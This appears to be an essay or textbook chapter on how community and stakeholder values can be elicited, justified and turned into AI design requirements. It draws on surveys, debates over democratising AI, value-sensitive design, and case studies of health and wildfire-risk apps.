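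Practitioners have an interest in the copyright question because free training data makes their work easier, while the resulting systems may compete with the writers and artists who supplied it. Loakman and Lin raise this possible conflict of interest themselves. A list of abstract values would not reveal it, because a practitioner can sincerely rank privacy and fairness highest and still think asking millions of authors for permission is unworkable.

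The survey relied on volunteers from university mailing lists, Reddit and a survey-exchange site, so its percentages don't reliably describe the whole population. The direction of the gap is better established. Loakman and Lin report that a much larger American survey by the Pew Research Center also found experts more optimistic than the public about AI. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that academic experts considered some uses of AI risky and others safe, while the public saw most of them as relatively risky.

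### The same word with different meanings

When a survey defines its terms for respondents, its results cannot show whether they would define those terms differently. The American survey, for example, defined an AI system as respecting privacy if its developers collected as little sensitive data as possible, gave notice and asked for consent. Respondents could say how much they cared about that, but not whether it was what they meant by privacy.

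Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, left the definitions open. They interviewed 14 AI experts from 10 countries, including Kenya, Bangladesh, Jamaica and New Zealand, and asked them to define five common values in their own cultural context. Three of these values changed substantially:

- Privacy became something that families and communities hold together. One participant objected that privacy laws recognise only the individual. On this view, one person's consent may not be enough to release information about her relatives.
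- Transparency meant being able to question a system and hold someone to account, more than receiving technical information. One participant described farmers who asked how an AI tool knew that it would rain. Nobody could tell them, and they became uneasy about sharing their data.
- Fairness began with access and representation. A participant remarked that "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it".

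The American survey defined a fair system as one that treats everyone equally and works equally well regardless of race, gender, sexual orientation and ability. A farming app could meet that definition and still be useless to farmers without smartphones.

These interviews are weak evidence about whole cultures. The researchers approached 62 experts, and most of the 14 they interviewed worked in universities or the technology industry, so few can have been typical users. Asking people to define a value "based on your cultural context" also encourages them to look for cultural differences. The paper attributes a remark about Māori families to a participant it lists under Bangladesh. Oguine and colleagues acknowledge that the participants do not represent their cultures. The interviews show that informed people can mean different things by the same word, but not how common each meaning is.

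### What practitioners do with their values

In *From Values to Frameworks*, Roberts and Zarrin (2025) studied how practitioners reason when values conflict. They interviewed 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little supervision. The interviewer presented three dilemmas that got harder in stages. In one, an agent assigns jobs to field workers and turns out to favour men, younger people and people without children. Customers are also using its recommendations to help decide bonuses and promotions.

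The interviewer had designed the dilemmas around the 12 values from the American survey, but most participants very rarely reasoned from those values. Roberts and Zarrin found three other patterns:

- Customer-centric reasoning appealed to the law, the business and the customer's right to decide. A software engineer asked, "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?"
- Design-centric reasoning looked for technical safeguards, such as having a person review the agent's suggestions.
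- Ethics-centric reasoning held the company to a higher standard than the law. "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong," said a product manager.

Most participants favoured one pattern throughout. An engineer who ranks fairness first in a survey might therefore respond to the scheduling agent by asking whether it is legal and whether the customer can change the settings. The study cannot show how common this is, because it had only 11 participants and some of their answers could have fit more than one category.

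Employers also limit how far practitioners can act on their values. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that practitioners had become more aware of responsible AI but often still lacked the training and organisational support to carry it out. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States and only nine included anyone from Asia, so this literature mostly describes Western practitioners.

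Language models show a similar gap between stated and applied priorities. Yamani and colleagues gave the American survey to models released in 2024, since superseded. The eight most consistent models chose the same top five values as the practitioners, including fairness. When asked to choose between two values, they generally put privacy and fairness ahead of performance. But when they ranked requirements for actual software, performance came first or second in three of the four settings. A developer who asks a model to stand in for the public may get values closer to those of practitioners, and then a product plan that doesn't follow them.

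### Asking the public about other people's benefits

Few members of the public will ever be subject to a particular AI system. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested whether this matters for welfare, where governments have used AI to speed up decisions and, as in Amsterdam, to look for fraud. The study ran three surveys with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain.

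The first survey had 987 participants, who were representative of Americans by age, sex and ethnicity. About 20% were claiming benefits. Participants considered 36 versions of a trade-off in which an AI program decided benefit claims one to six weeks faster than public servants but wrongly rejected 5 to 30% more of them. For each version, they marked a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). Half answered for themselves. In the other half, claimants guessed how non-claimants would answer, and vice versa.

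The second survey covered 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom claimed Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. This time the researchers paid participants three pence for every guess within five points of the other group's average.

| Difference on the 100-point scale | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants' own answers, compared with those of non-claimants | 5.9 lower | 5.7 lower |
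| Non-claimants' guesses about claimants | 6.4 too high | 4.2 too high |
| Claimants' guesses about non-claimants | 4.8 too low | 0.9 too low (not statistically significant) |

In the American survey, non-claimants guessed that claimants' answers would be about as high as their own. The British non-claimants' guesses, made with money at stake, closed only about a quarter of the gap between their own answers and those of claimants. The researchers found no credible evidence that knowing a claimant, having claimed other benefits in the past or expecting to claim in future made guesses more accurate.

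In the third survey, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants and non-claimants gave fairly similar weight to wrongful rejections, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. Non-claimants who tried to answer as claimants overestimated how much speed mattered to claimants. They may have reasonably assumed that a person short of money wants a decision as soon as possible.

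*Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), the Max Planck Society's summary of research that one of its institutes took part in, reports that non-claimants overestimated claimants' trust in AI. Strictly, the first two surveys measured whether people preferred an AI program to a public servant. The summary also reports that a right to appeal to a human slightly increased trust, but Dong and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on people's preferences.

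These results are a problem for any government that polls "the public" before it automates a service. If a fifth of respondents are claimants and they score 5.9 points lower than everyone else, the overall average is about 1 point below the non-claimants' average and nearly 5 points above the claimants'. A bigger poll would only measure that average more precisely. The British respondents, taken together, would accept a rise of five percentage points in wrongful rejections for each week saved. A minister could cite this figure as public consent, although half of those respondents would never have a claim rejected.

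A better poll would recruit enough claimants to report their answers separately, as the British survey did. Asking non-claimants to speak for them is a poor substitute. The two groups differed by only six points on a 100-point scale, however, so many claimants like the AI program more than the average non-claimant does. The choices were also hypothetical, and someone who accepts a slightly higher risk of wrongful rejection in a survey might feel differently when they need the money for rent.

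Even if a government polls claimants separately from the public, the results could hide the views of a minority whom the software wrongly flags more often, such as the people with irregular hours in the earlier benefits example. The government would need to know whom the errors affect before choosing whom to ask.

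## Why should a community's values count in a design decision?

Suppose a town council is buying software to rank applicants for social housing, and a survey finds that most residents want people who grew up in the town to come first. The council needs a reason beyond the survey result to give residents' values weight in deciding what the software should do, because a sincere and popular value can still be unfair or mistaken.

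*Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) distinguishes instrumental from intrinsic reasons for participation. A reason is instrumental if participation is useful for something else, such as making a system work better, and intrinsic if including affected people is right in itself. The difference matters most when participation is expensive. If a council has only instrumental reasons for holding workshops, it should stop once it finds a cheaper way to get equally good software, but if it has intrinsic reasons, it should probably continue.

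### Four arguments for a say

The most familiar argument is instrumental and concerns knowledge:

1. A council makes better decisions about a system when it knows how the system will affect people.
2. Affected people know about some effects that designers don't.
3. Therefore, the council should involve affected people.

An applicant might know, for example, that people who sleep on friends' sofas rarely have the proof of address that the software treats as a sign of local ties. That is a reason to consult her, but a good interview might be enough to learn what she knows, so it isn't a reason to give her a vote. She is also a better authority on what happens to people without an address than on whether birthplace should matter.

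Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider two ways of extending the argument from facts to values. One relies on the claim that people know best what is good for them. Supporters would have to show that this holds for the system in question, and explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests. The other uses Condorcet's jury theorem, which applies to majority votes on questions with a correct answer. If voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows. With 101 voters who each have a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

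If each voter's chance is only 45%, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure. The theorem also requires voters to be independent, and residents who all read the same local newspaper aren't. Steingrüber and Baum add that a panel of experts could use the same theorem. They also point out that it assumes an objective answer, which is awkward for anyone who favours a vote because they doubt that such an answer exists.

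Companies have their own instrumental reasons to consider a community's values. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) argues that democratic processes cost a company much less than complying with regulation later or losing market value along with public trust. This might persuade a board of directors, but it gives the company no reason to prefer the community's values to any others that would avoid those costs equally well.

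Another argument starts from power, and it works even if affected people know nothing special:

1. Anyone who restricts what other people can do owes them a justification.
2. When reasonable people disagree about values, nobody can justify a restriction by proving that their own values are correct.
3. A say in the decision can supply the missing justification.
4. Therefore, people whom a system restricts have a claim to a say in it.

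Steingrüber and Baum raise objections to every step of this argument. In one of their examples, an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because of the values its makers gave it. They hold that this coerces the user only if she cannot easily shop some other way. If she can, the assistant is no more coercive than a supermarket that stocks only vegan food, and the remedy may be to keep rival assistants on the market. People who need social housing can seldom apply to another council, so their claim is much stronger.

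Experts might also justify a restriction without a vote by using a rule for moral uncertainty, such as "maximise expected choiceworthiness", which Steingrüber and Baum discuss. It scores each option under several moral theories and weights each score by how plausible the theory is. Suppose the council's ethicist gives 70% weight to the view that only need matters and 30% to the view that local ties matter too. If ranking by need scores 10 on the first view and 4 on the second, its total is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. If ranking by birthplace scores 0 and 10, its total is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 10 = 3, so the rule favours ranking by need. Residents may fairly question whether the ethicist should choose the weights.

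In *Position: The Right to AI*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) argue that every person and community affected by AI is entitled to shape and govern it. They adapt the "right to the city", the French philosopher Henri Lefebvre's idea that residents should shape urban life. One reason they give is that people collectively produce the data AI depends on. This supports sharing the benefits of AI, but contributing to something does not always give people a right to control it. For example, shoppers' purchases determine what a supermarket stocks, but few people would say this entitles shoppers to run it.

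A third argument is based on legitimacy. A decision is legitimate, in the sense used here, if people who would have chosen differently still have good reason to accept it, as the losers of a fair election do.

1. People have reason to accept the result of a fair procedure, even if they dislike it.
2. A procedure is fair only if those who must live with the result can take part as equals.
3. Therefore, participation helps to make the result legitimate.

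A legitimate decision can still be a bad one, so this argument shows at most that the council may act on residents' values, not that those values are good. It also faces what Steingrüber and Baum call a bootstrapping problem: any democratic procedure rests on values that somebody might reasonably reject, such as the idea that everyone's vote should count equally, and a vote on the voting rules would rest on such values too. They also worry that any values everyone can accept will be too vague to guide a system, much like the frameworks' principles. Someone would then have to make them specific, which again risks imposing one group's values on another.

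Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, base their case on respect:

1. Institutions should treat people as equals.
2. An institution that settles important matters in people's lives without listening to them does not treat them as equals, even if it settles those matters well.
3. Therefore, institutions should listen, whether or not this improves the outcome.

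Wielinga and Buijsman draw on research that found people in court care about a fair hearing whether or not they win. They also cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues (2019), in which groups used an algorithm to divide goods. People did not think the algorithm was fairer after it was explained to them, but they did after a chance to discuss and change the result, even though 80% of the groups changed nothing. Wielinga and Buijsman think this was because people had been heard, but acknowledge that they may instead have discovered that the algorithm had already found the best division.

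People can also feel fairly treated when they are not, so the argument cannot rest on psychology alone. Wielinga and Buijsman draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that people are dominated when others can set the conditions of their actions and they have no comparable power in return. On this view, listening must include a real possibility of changing the decision, so a council cannot show respect by holding a hearing after it has signed the contract.

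Even together, the four arguments support only a community's right to take part in a design decision. The council could take residents' views seriously and still refuse to rank applicants by birthplace.

### Himmelreich's case against broad participation

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposes the call for more people to be more involved in more decisions about AI. He raises five objections to extending democracy in this way, though he does not object to democracy itself.

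Himmelreich first objects that AI creates no new need for legitimacy. Participation takes time and money and may lead to worse decisions, so it requires a justification. As Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct his argument, that justification would exist if AI coerced people, had pervasive effects on their lives or drew them into new systems of cooperation. Himmelreich thinks AI does none of these things by itself. By his reasoning, the coercion comes from the council rather than the housing software, because the council was deciding who got a home long before it had any software.

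He argues that participation therefore duplicates existing institutions. The town has elected councillors, and above them are a legislature and the courts. If these work badly, a new forum for AI won't fix them.

Participation also leads to injustice because it takes time, money and freedom to organise, and the people most exposed to harm tend to have the least of these. Evening workshops on the housing software would probably attract retired homeowners more readily than single mothers in temporary accommodation, and the council might then give the homeowners' views extra weight because they took part.

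Himmelreich also calls broad participation morally myopic because it leads to oversights and creates new moral problems. For example, residents might never consider families who have not yet moved to the town.

His last objection is that participation is the wrong remedy. Demands to democratise AI usually follow some injustice, such as a hiring system that discriminates. But a majority may not notice or mind the discrimination. If the software wrongly ranks disabled applicants last, someone needs to correct the ranking, whatever the majority thinks.

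Himmelreich wants to improve the democratic quality of the administrative and executive parts of government rather than broaden participation. In the example, that might mean closer scrutiny of the officials who choose and run the software.

### The replies

The charge of duplication is the easiest to answer because, as Wielinga and Buijsman point out, laws leave many important choices open. A legislature that requires watermarks on AI-generated content has not decided that companies may replace their translators with AI. They also cite research finding that civil servants in Dutch municipalities often introduced algorithms without any political decision. Existing institutions therefore miss some important choices, but this supports Himmelreich's plan to reform the administration at least as well as it supports workshops.

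In *"Democratizing AI" and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin (2024) objects that Himmelreich has a narrow idea of democracy, mostly competitive elections and vote counting. Lin agrees that majority rule can silence marginalised people, but sees more promise in panels of randomly selected citizens who study and discuss a question before making recommendations. Lin is also less confident than Himmelreich in existing institutions, because industry and the rich can capture them. However, Lin acknowledges that a company or government can ignore a panel's recommendations.

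Wielinga and Buijsman concede that participation can exploit people by using their knowledge mainly to benefit whoever owns the system. They suggest paying participants and asking them to help govern systems more than design them, since governing takes less work and gives them more control. Some people will be too ill to take part even for pay, and officials will have to learn about their needs in other ways.

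Maas and Moreno Inglés also accept that participation takes substantial resources and that involving everyone is neither feasible nor desirable, so they would settle for representative groups. But they reject the claim that AI doesn't coerce. They argue that a single system may add no new coercion, but that hospitals, banks and courts now rely on AI so heavily that nobody in a modern society can opt out of it. They add that nobody can separate the effects of software from those of the institution around it, because developers build values into a system and its use then reinforces them.

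The point about built-in values is the more convincing argument for participation in design. When officials compared applications by hand, "local ties" was a matter of judgement, and an official could make an exception for someone who had fled a violent home. Software might replace that judgement with a fixed 20 points. The argument about coercion is weaker because a say over one system does not let anyone opt out of all the others. It is a better argument for laws and public institutions.

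That is where Maas and Moreno Inglés end up. They compare developers who choose whom to consult, and which suggestions to use, to a benevolent dictator, who may treat his subjects well but can stop whenever he likes. Voluntary participation leaves developers with this arbitrary power, so they propose three changes:

- Regulation would make participation compulsory. The EU's AI Act, they note, asks for it only loosely. Its explanatory text tells providers of AI systems to involve outside stakeholders "when relevant" when choosing how to manage risks, and adds that organisations using high-risk systems "could involve" them in assessing the impact.
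- Auditing would fall to an independent person or body with a legal right to join the design process. The auditor would suggest whom to include and check how developers used what they heard. Developers would have to disclose this, and participants could contest it.
- Ownership would change, because a few companies control the computing power and data that AI needs. Maas and Moreno Inglés suggest cooperatives and other forms of shared ownership, managed at the most local level possible, but admit that there is no clear plan for getting there.

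They also want affected people to be able to refuse a system altogether, an option that participants seldom have.

After this reply, the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Both want stronger public institutions and doubt that inviting more people is enough. They still disagree about whether the law should make developers involve affected people, and the objection about unequal burdens applies to compulsory workshops as much as to voluntary ones. The wider debate continues. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, but allow that democratisation may well have drawbacks.

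### Divided communities, hostile majorities and unchosen spokespeople

So far the argument has treated a community as having a single set of values. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, criticises the underlying picture, in which an authentic community of good, powerless people agree on what is right and a rootless elite overrides them. The residents of the town in the example disagree about what should count. Young adults who still live with their parents may favour local ties, while recent arrivals want the council to consider only need, and people who have waited nine years want the queue to count.

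When a community is divided like this, a designer cannot simply build in "the community's values". Averaging the three positions might produce a ranking that nobody supports. The argument from knowledge gives the council a reason to find out what each group knows, and the argument from power gives every group of applicants a claim to take part. Neither argument settles whose values should prevail. The council could adopt a voting rule or look for a design that all the groups can tolerate. It could also publish the disagreement and let the elected councillors decide, which would at least make clear who is responsible.

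The case is harder when a majority would harm a minority. If few members of an ethnic minority grew up in the town, ranking applicants by birthplace pushes them down the list without mentioning ethnicity. The arguments for participation do not support the majority here, because minority applicants are also subject to the software, and a vote they were certain to lose hardly justifies the result to them. Wielinga and Buijsman conclude that majority voting is not enough, and that oppressed groups need systematic representation, with due weight given to their views. That would help, but a well-represented minority can still lose, so protecting it reliably requires limits on what the majority may decide.

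A council may try to avoid these difficulties by inviting one person to speak for a whole group, such as a religious leader or the head of a tenants' association. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme historical version of this. In the 1920s, British colonial administrators in Africa used the authority of local chiefs to enforce colonial rules. They could then claim legitimacy because local people appeared to take part in government.

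Wielinga and Buijsman borrow a distinction from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who asked whether people accept their representative, whether the representative resembles them and whether she advances their interests. A spokesperson can meet some of these tests but not others. Tenants may accept an elected chair who, unlike them, owns her home. A tenant chosen by lottery may resemble the others but have no authority from them. A housing lawyer might serve the tenants' interests best without resembling them or having their acceptance. Wielinga and Buijsman do not resolve this dilemma, which they regard as a problem for every kind of representative government.

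Still, a spokesperson only has to be well informed to tell the council how its forms confuse people, but she needs the group's authority to agree to something on its behalf. Otherwise her approval is only one person's opinion. Before accepting her agreement, the council should find out how she came to speak for the group, whether its members can replace her and which of them disagree with her.

### A floor of human rights

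One proposal for limiting majorities is to set minimum human rights protections that apply everywhere and let communities decide the rest. This would give community values a large role without assuming that they are always right. In the example, no council could discriminate by race or deny applicants an appeal, but each could decide how much weight to give time on the waiting list.

Pak-Hang Wong explains in *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) that, without minimum ethical standards, people who want to violate an important value can appeal to local culture, claiming either that the culture lacks that value or that it has a conflicting one. A government might defend mass surveillance, for instance, by saying that its citizens have never cared about privacy, or that they care more about order.

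Some such claims may be true, and an outsider who dismisses them all will sometimes impose foreign values. But a community can understand a value differently without lacking it, as with the family privacy that Oguine and colleagues heard about. It also matters who makes the claim. When officials say that citizens do not mind surveillance, the citizens' silence is weak evidence if they would be punished for complaining.

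The floor shares two problems with the frameworks' principles. People who agree on a right may still disagree about what it requires, and communities that had no part in writing the floor may reasonably see it as an imposition. It is also hard to know how high to set the floor so that it protects minorities and still leaves communities enough to decide.

Younas (2025), in *Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics*, rejects the choice between universal principles and separate local moralities, arguing that values take shape through exchange between cultures. For example, an idea of fairness might draw on distributive justice, Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity at once. On this view, people from many traditions would write the floor together. Younas cites the themes shared by more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world as evidence that such exchange is already happening.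 This evidence is weak, since Jobin and colleagues found that documents can use the same headings for quite different things. Exchange between cultures may also take decades, and minorities need protection in the meantime.

### What participation is evidence of

What the council can learn from residents' moral judgements depends partly on what makes a moral claim true, the subject of metaethics.

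Moral realists believe that there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If they are right, residents who favour ranking by birthplace are like witnesses in a trial. Their testimony is evidence, and it is stronger if they are well informed and have nothing to gain, but they can all be wrong. Wielinga and Buijsman use John Rawls's term "imperfect procedural justice" for cases like this, where there is a correct outcome but no foolproof way to reach it.

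For a relativist, moral claims are true or false only relative to some standard, such as a community's. Careful participation would then be the best evidence of what is right in a community, because what is right there is what the community believes on reflection. But the council would have to decide whether the relevant community is the town, the applicants or the ethnic minority. A resident who campaigned against the birthplace rule might also be wrong simply because her neighbours disagreed, unless their deeper commitments supported her view. Relativism also doesn't oblige outsiders to defer to the town, because "Everyone should respect local values" is itself a universal rule, which a relativist can't treat as true for everyone.

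According to constructivists, moral truths are whatever people would agree to under a fair procedure. If a real procedure were fair enough, participation would help to make the answer right, rather than being evidence of some further fact. Rawls called this "pure procedural justice" and gave the example of a series of fair bets, after which any division of the money is fair. On this view, leaving out homeless applicants makes the answer itself defective, as well as depriving the council of information. Many constructivists, however, have in mind an ideal procedure with equal and fully informed participants. A town hall workshop falls well short of that, so its conclusions are at best evidence of what such people would agree to. Constructivists also face the bootstrapping problem in full, because they need to know what makes a procedure fair before it can begin.

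## How are a community's values turned into design requirements?

To respect a community's values, a design team has to find out what people care about, work out what that means for a particular product, and write requirements that an engineer can implement and test. The second step involves most of the judgement. Two teams can hear the same residents ask for privacy, interpret the request in different but reasonable ways, and build quite different apps.

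### The three investigations of value-sensitive design

The best-known method is value-sensitive design. Batya Friedman and colleagues have worked on it since the 1980s, originally in research on how people use computers, according to Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*. Ziegfeld, Kox and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning AI Systems with Human Values*, describe its three kinds of investigation:

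- The conceptual investigation identifies the stakeholders and clarifies what the relevant values mean.
- The empirical investigation gathers evidence about stakeholders' experiences and about which values they put first.
- The technical investigation examines how particular design choices would support or hinder those values.

Direct stakeholders use the technology, while indirect stakeholders are affected by it without using it. With the council's housing software, the staff are direct stakeholders and the applicants are indirect ones, even though the applicants have the most to lose.

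A sincerely held value can still be unfair, so Van de Poel wants designers to ask what reasons support the values people state, preferably by deliberating with stakeholders rather than deciding alone. Some values may be rejected at this step, which gives whoever judges the reasons a good deal of power over the result.

### From value to norm to requirement

In 2013 Van de Poel proposed a "values hierarchy" for the middle step, with values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. A norm describes what respecting the value means in one setting. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* retells his example of housing for hens. The value is animal welfare. Because hens like to walk about, a norm might be that they have room to do so, and a requirement might be a minimum floor area for each bird.

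A team can also work upwards from a requirement by asking what it is for. If nobody can name a value that the requirement serves, the team should probably drop it.

The steps down the hierarchy are not deductions, because people can understand the same value in different ways. Van de Poel shows this with a health app and three accounts of privacy:

| What privacy means | What the app has to do |
|---|---|
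| Secrecy: other people do not know the information | Collect as little data as possible, store it anonymously where possible and delete it after a time |
| Control: people decide who gets which information, and for what purpose | Let users make these choices and change them later, and keep a record of them |
| Fit with the context: information goes only where people find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not an employer | Establish the rules for sharing beforehand and build them into the app |

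Under the second account, a user could agree to send her medical data to her employer. Under the third, the app might refuse to send it. A survey in which everyone ranks privacy first would not help a designer choose between these accounts. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) says the norms should be complete enough that meeting them counts as honouring the value, which is a demanding standard. She also wants teams to document whom they asked and how.

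Values can also conflict. A lighter car uses less energy but has less room for safety features. Van de Poel describes four responses: score the designs and pick the best overall, set a minimum for each value, find another acceptable way to specify one of the values, or invent a design that avoids the conflict. When the conflict is between people, designers can use "value dams and flows", a method from value-sensitive design. They leave out features that some stakeholders strongly oppose (dams) and usually include those that most stakeholders want (flows). This is a rule of thumb, and more formal rules for combining conflicting judgements are studied separately.

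### What workshops, storyboards and prototypes reveal

A survey can show how many people chose each answer, but its designers have to think of the answers first. Ziegfeld and colleagues, at the Dutch research organisation TNO, tried a different approach with an app for people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease with dangerous flare-ups. The app estimates the risk of a flare-up from a questionnaire and three sensors, then recommends home care, medication or a call to a health professional.

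The researchers talked to health workers and two patients, and turned their dilemmas into three illustrated stories about the app in use. They then asked three colleagues what the app should do in each story, and why. The participants found it hard to name values, even with a list in front of them. They gave personal examples instead, which the facilitator put into value terms, checking the wording with them where possible.

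The stories did lead participants to disagree, however, about whether the app should send a smoker to the doctor more often than a non-smoker with milder symptoms. One thought that people would hide their smoking if they felt judged, and that the app should not discriminate by lifestyle. Another objected that an app that ignored smoking would treat the symptoms but not the cause. Their disagreement about fairness turned into one about whether to include a question about smoking in a form.

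A second workshop aimed at rules that a programmer could use. A pharmacist, a paediatric nurse and a rehabilitation doctor who has COPD herself or himself received cards for measurable factors, such as pain and stress, each with a five-point scale. They placed coloured chips on the scales to mark which recommendations were acceptable at each level. Three results would have been hard to get from a fixed questionnaire:

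- The researchers' cards included pain but not shortness of breath, which matters more in COPD. The participants wrote it on a blank card and put it among their top three factors.
- They refused to let a shortage of staff affect the advice.
- They decided that when factors point to different recommendations, the most cautious should win. If the recommendations are numbered 1 to 3 in order of urgency, the app simply takes the highest number.

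Each workshop had three people, and the first included only colleagues, so this was a trial of the method and cannot show what COPD patients in general want.

Prototypes, like the UTOPIA project's mock-ups, add evidence of what happens when people use a design. In *User design and testing of SmartHeart*, people with heart failure asked for simpler navigation, larger fonts and alerts set to their own thresholds. They were highly satisfied with the resulting interface, but tests of the prototype also exposed reliability faults that a drawing of the app could not have revealed.

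### A wildfire app for Los Angeles County

The January 2025 fires in Los Angeles County destroyed more than 16,000 structures, sometimes burning one house but not the one next door. *From Community Values to AI Design Constraints* (Hosseini, Azarbayjani and colleagues, 2026) examines a proposed phone app that would estimate the fire risk to a single property. Residents would upload photographs of the outside of their homes, and the app would combine them with data such as satellite images and weather records. It would then give a score and suggest ways to reduce the risk.

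The researchers consulted residents before anyone had trained a model. They had only eight sketched screens to show, with an invented risk score of 72 out of 100, plus or minus 10 points, labelled "high risk". Seven residents discussed the idea and completed a survey during a 90-minute online town hall on 10 December 2025. Another 23 watched a recording and completed the same survey by mid-March 2026. The researchers counted the survey answers, looked for correlations between them, and sorted the written comments and the discussion into themes.

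The sample of 30 is small, and the researchers recruited whoever they could reach. Three respondents lived in Pasadena and none in Altadena or Pacific Palisades, the other two communities at the centre of the disaster. Five in six had never had to evacuate or had their property damaged by wildfire. Two thirds said they would probably use the app.

Hosseini and colleagues organised the findings in an "AI Value Map". It has nine rows, each of which links a value to the evidence for it, to one or more requirements, and to what may go wrong if designers ignore them. Insurance shows how the procedure works:

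1. **Residents' words.** One respondent feared that the app's makers might end up "selling my info to insurance companies". Another hoped to use the app to keep the house in a condition that insurers like, and so avoid losing cover.
2. **Related evidence.** Of the 28 people who answered a question about their concerns, 18 chose privacy or data security and 11 chose the use of their photographs. Only 7 of the 30 would share their result with an insurer.
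3. **Value.** The researchers filed these findings under two headings, privacy boundaries and the tension between trust and insurance.
4. **Requirement.** The app has no connection to insurers by default. It sends no photograph or score to any third party unless the resident separately and explicitly opts in, but residents can export their own records.
5. **Risk of ignoring it.** Residents may stop uploading photographs or sharing results.

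The requirement is a constraint on data, and an engineer could test it by checking that an insurer's request returns nothing when no consent is on record.

It also depends on the researchers' decision to treat privacy as control, the second account in the table above. The residents did not make that choice. If an insurer renewed policies only for customers who sent in their reports, residents would "consent" because they need insurance. The fear one resident expressed would then come true without breaching the requirement. No setting in the app could prevent this, but a law on what insurers may ask for could.

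Other rows of the Map constrain the model and the interface:

| What residents raised | Provisional requirement | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant lots, nearby vegetation and neighbours' upkeep affect a home's risk | Explain which shared conditions count towards the score, and evaluate the app in different neighbourhoods before claiming that it is fair | Model |
| A photograph does not show the wind | Show current local conditions, and make clear that the assessment from photographs leaves them out | Interface |
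| People asked what "72/100" meant, and 53% preferred a colour band, 27% a number and 20% a description | Show all three, with the colour most prominent, and highlight the features in the photograph that affect the score | Interface |
| Cost would stop 19 of 29 people from acting on the advice, and property rules would stop 11 | List free and cheap steps first, and give renters different advice from owners | Interface |

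In a few rows, the design requirement covers only part of the community's concern. When the researchers asked what the assessment might be missing, participants mentioned wind, and part of the resulting requirement was a notice that the assessment doesn't account for it. Cost was the largest obstacle to making homes safer, but an app can only sort its suggestions by price. A grant for clearing brush might do more good, but the researchers asked people about an app. Van de Poel reports a general criticism of designing for values that applies here, namely that a focus on technology can draw attention to the problems that technology can solve.

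Some of the evidence in the Map is also weaker than it looks. People who expected to use the app also expected to save or share their results (a correlation of 0.75), and the Map cites this as a reason to make results easy to save. But anyone who liked the idea of the app would tend to answer yes to both questions.

Hosseini and colleagues wrote the requirements themselves and call them provisional. The Map's main benefit is that residents could see and dispute how the researchers interpreted their remarks. Residents have not yet had that chance, but the researchers plan further design work with them, especially in the three communities at the centre of the fires.

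### Heart-failure patients redesign a prediction tool

*Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design* (Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop in which patients had more influence over the design. A European project was developing AI to help doctors decide, for example, whether someone who arrives at an emergency department with heart trouble can safely go home. Eleven people with heart failure took an online course and attended a webinar on AI, then did five sessions of design exercises over two days. At the end they designed their own ideal tool.

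At first the patients expected to comment on something that already existed. Once they felt free to design, two groups working separately arrived at much the same idea:

- The tool would be for patients, whereas the original was for clinicians.
- It would consider the whole person as well as the test results.
- It would describe the risk in words and give clear next steps, instead of showing a number.
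- It would give no prediction when it could not make a reliable one.
- Patients would choose how much explanation they saw. Since the prediction concerned their own risk of death, they also wanted emotional safeguards.

The first change is the most striking because an ordinary consultation would have assumed who the user was. A survey on how doctors should see the score, for example, could not have produced this change. But a doctor deciding whether to send someone home may still want the score, so the patients may have designed a second product rather than a better version of the first.

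The patients' designs still have to be translated into requirements. For example, they wanted the tool to give no prediction when it would be unreliable. The value behind this might be honesty or protection from needless fear, and the norm is that the tool should not present a guess as knowledge. To turn this into a requirement, somebody has to define "unreliable", perhaps as an uncertainty range wider than 20 percentage points. If the training data includes few patients with a rare condition, their ranges will probably be wider, so they will get no answer more often than everyone else. The patients' preference does not determine how strict the limit should be, and a stricter limit protects people from bad predictions but also excludes more of them from the service.

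The agreement between the two groups is encouraging, but it is not quite independent confirmation because both had the same preparation and followed the same programme. The researchers had built that programme around a published set of principles for trustworthy AI. The eleven participants may also be unusually confident patients, since they were willing to take a course and attend for two days. They said that one workshop is not enough, and that funding and rules often keep patients' ideas out of the finished tool. The researchers say the designs will go back to the project.

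### What engineers have to work with

Few product teams will run a two-day workshop on their own initiative, but they can use a standard from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. *Standard Model Process for Addressing Ethical Concerns during System Design* (2021), or IEEE 7000, sets out processes that organisations of any size can follow while developing a concept. Engineers and managers consult selected stakeholders to elicit and prioritise ethical values. They then keep a record that traces those values through the description of how the system will operate to the ethical requirements and the design. The standard also calls for organisations to balance time and budget against long-term social responsibility, and stresses that top executives need to be committed.

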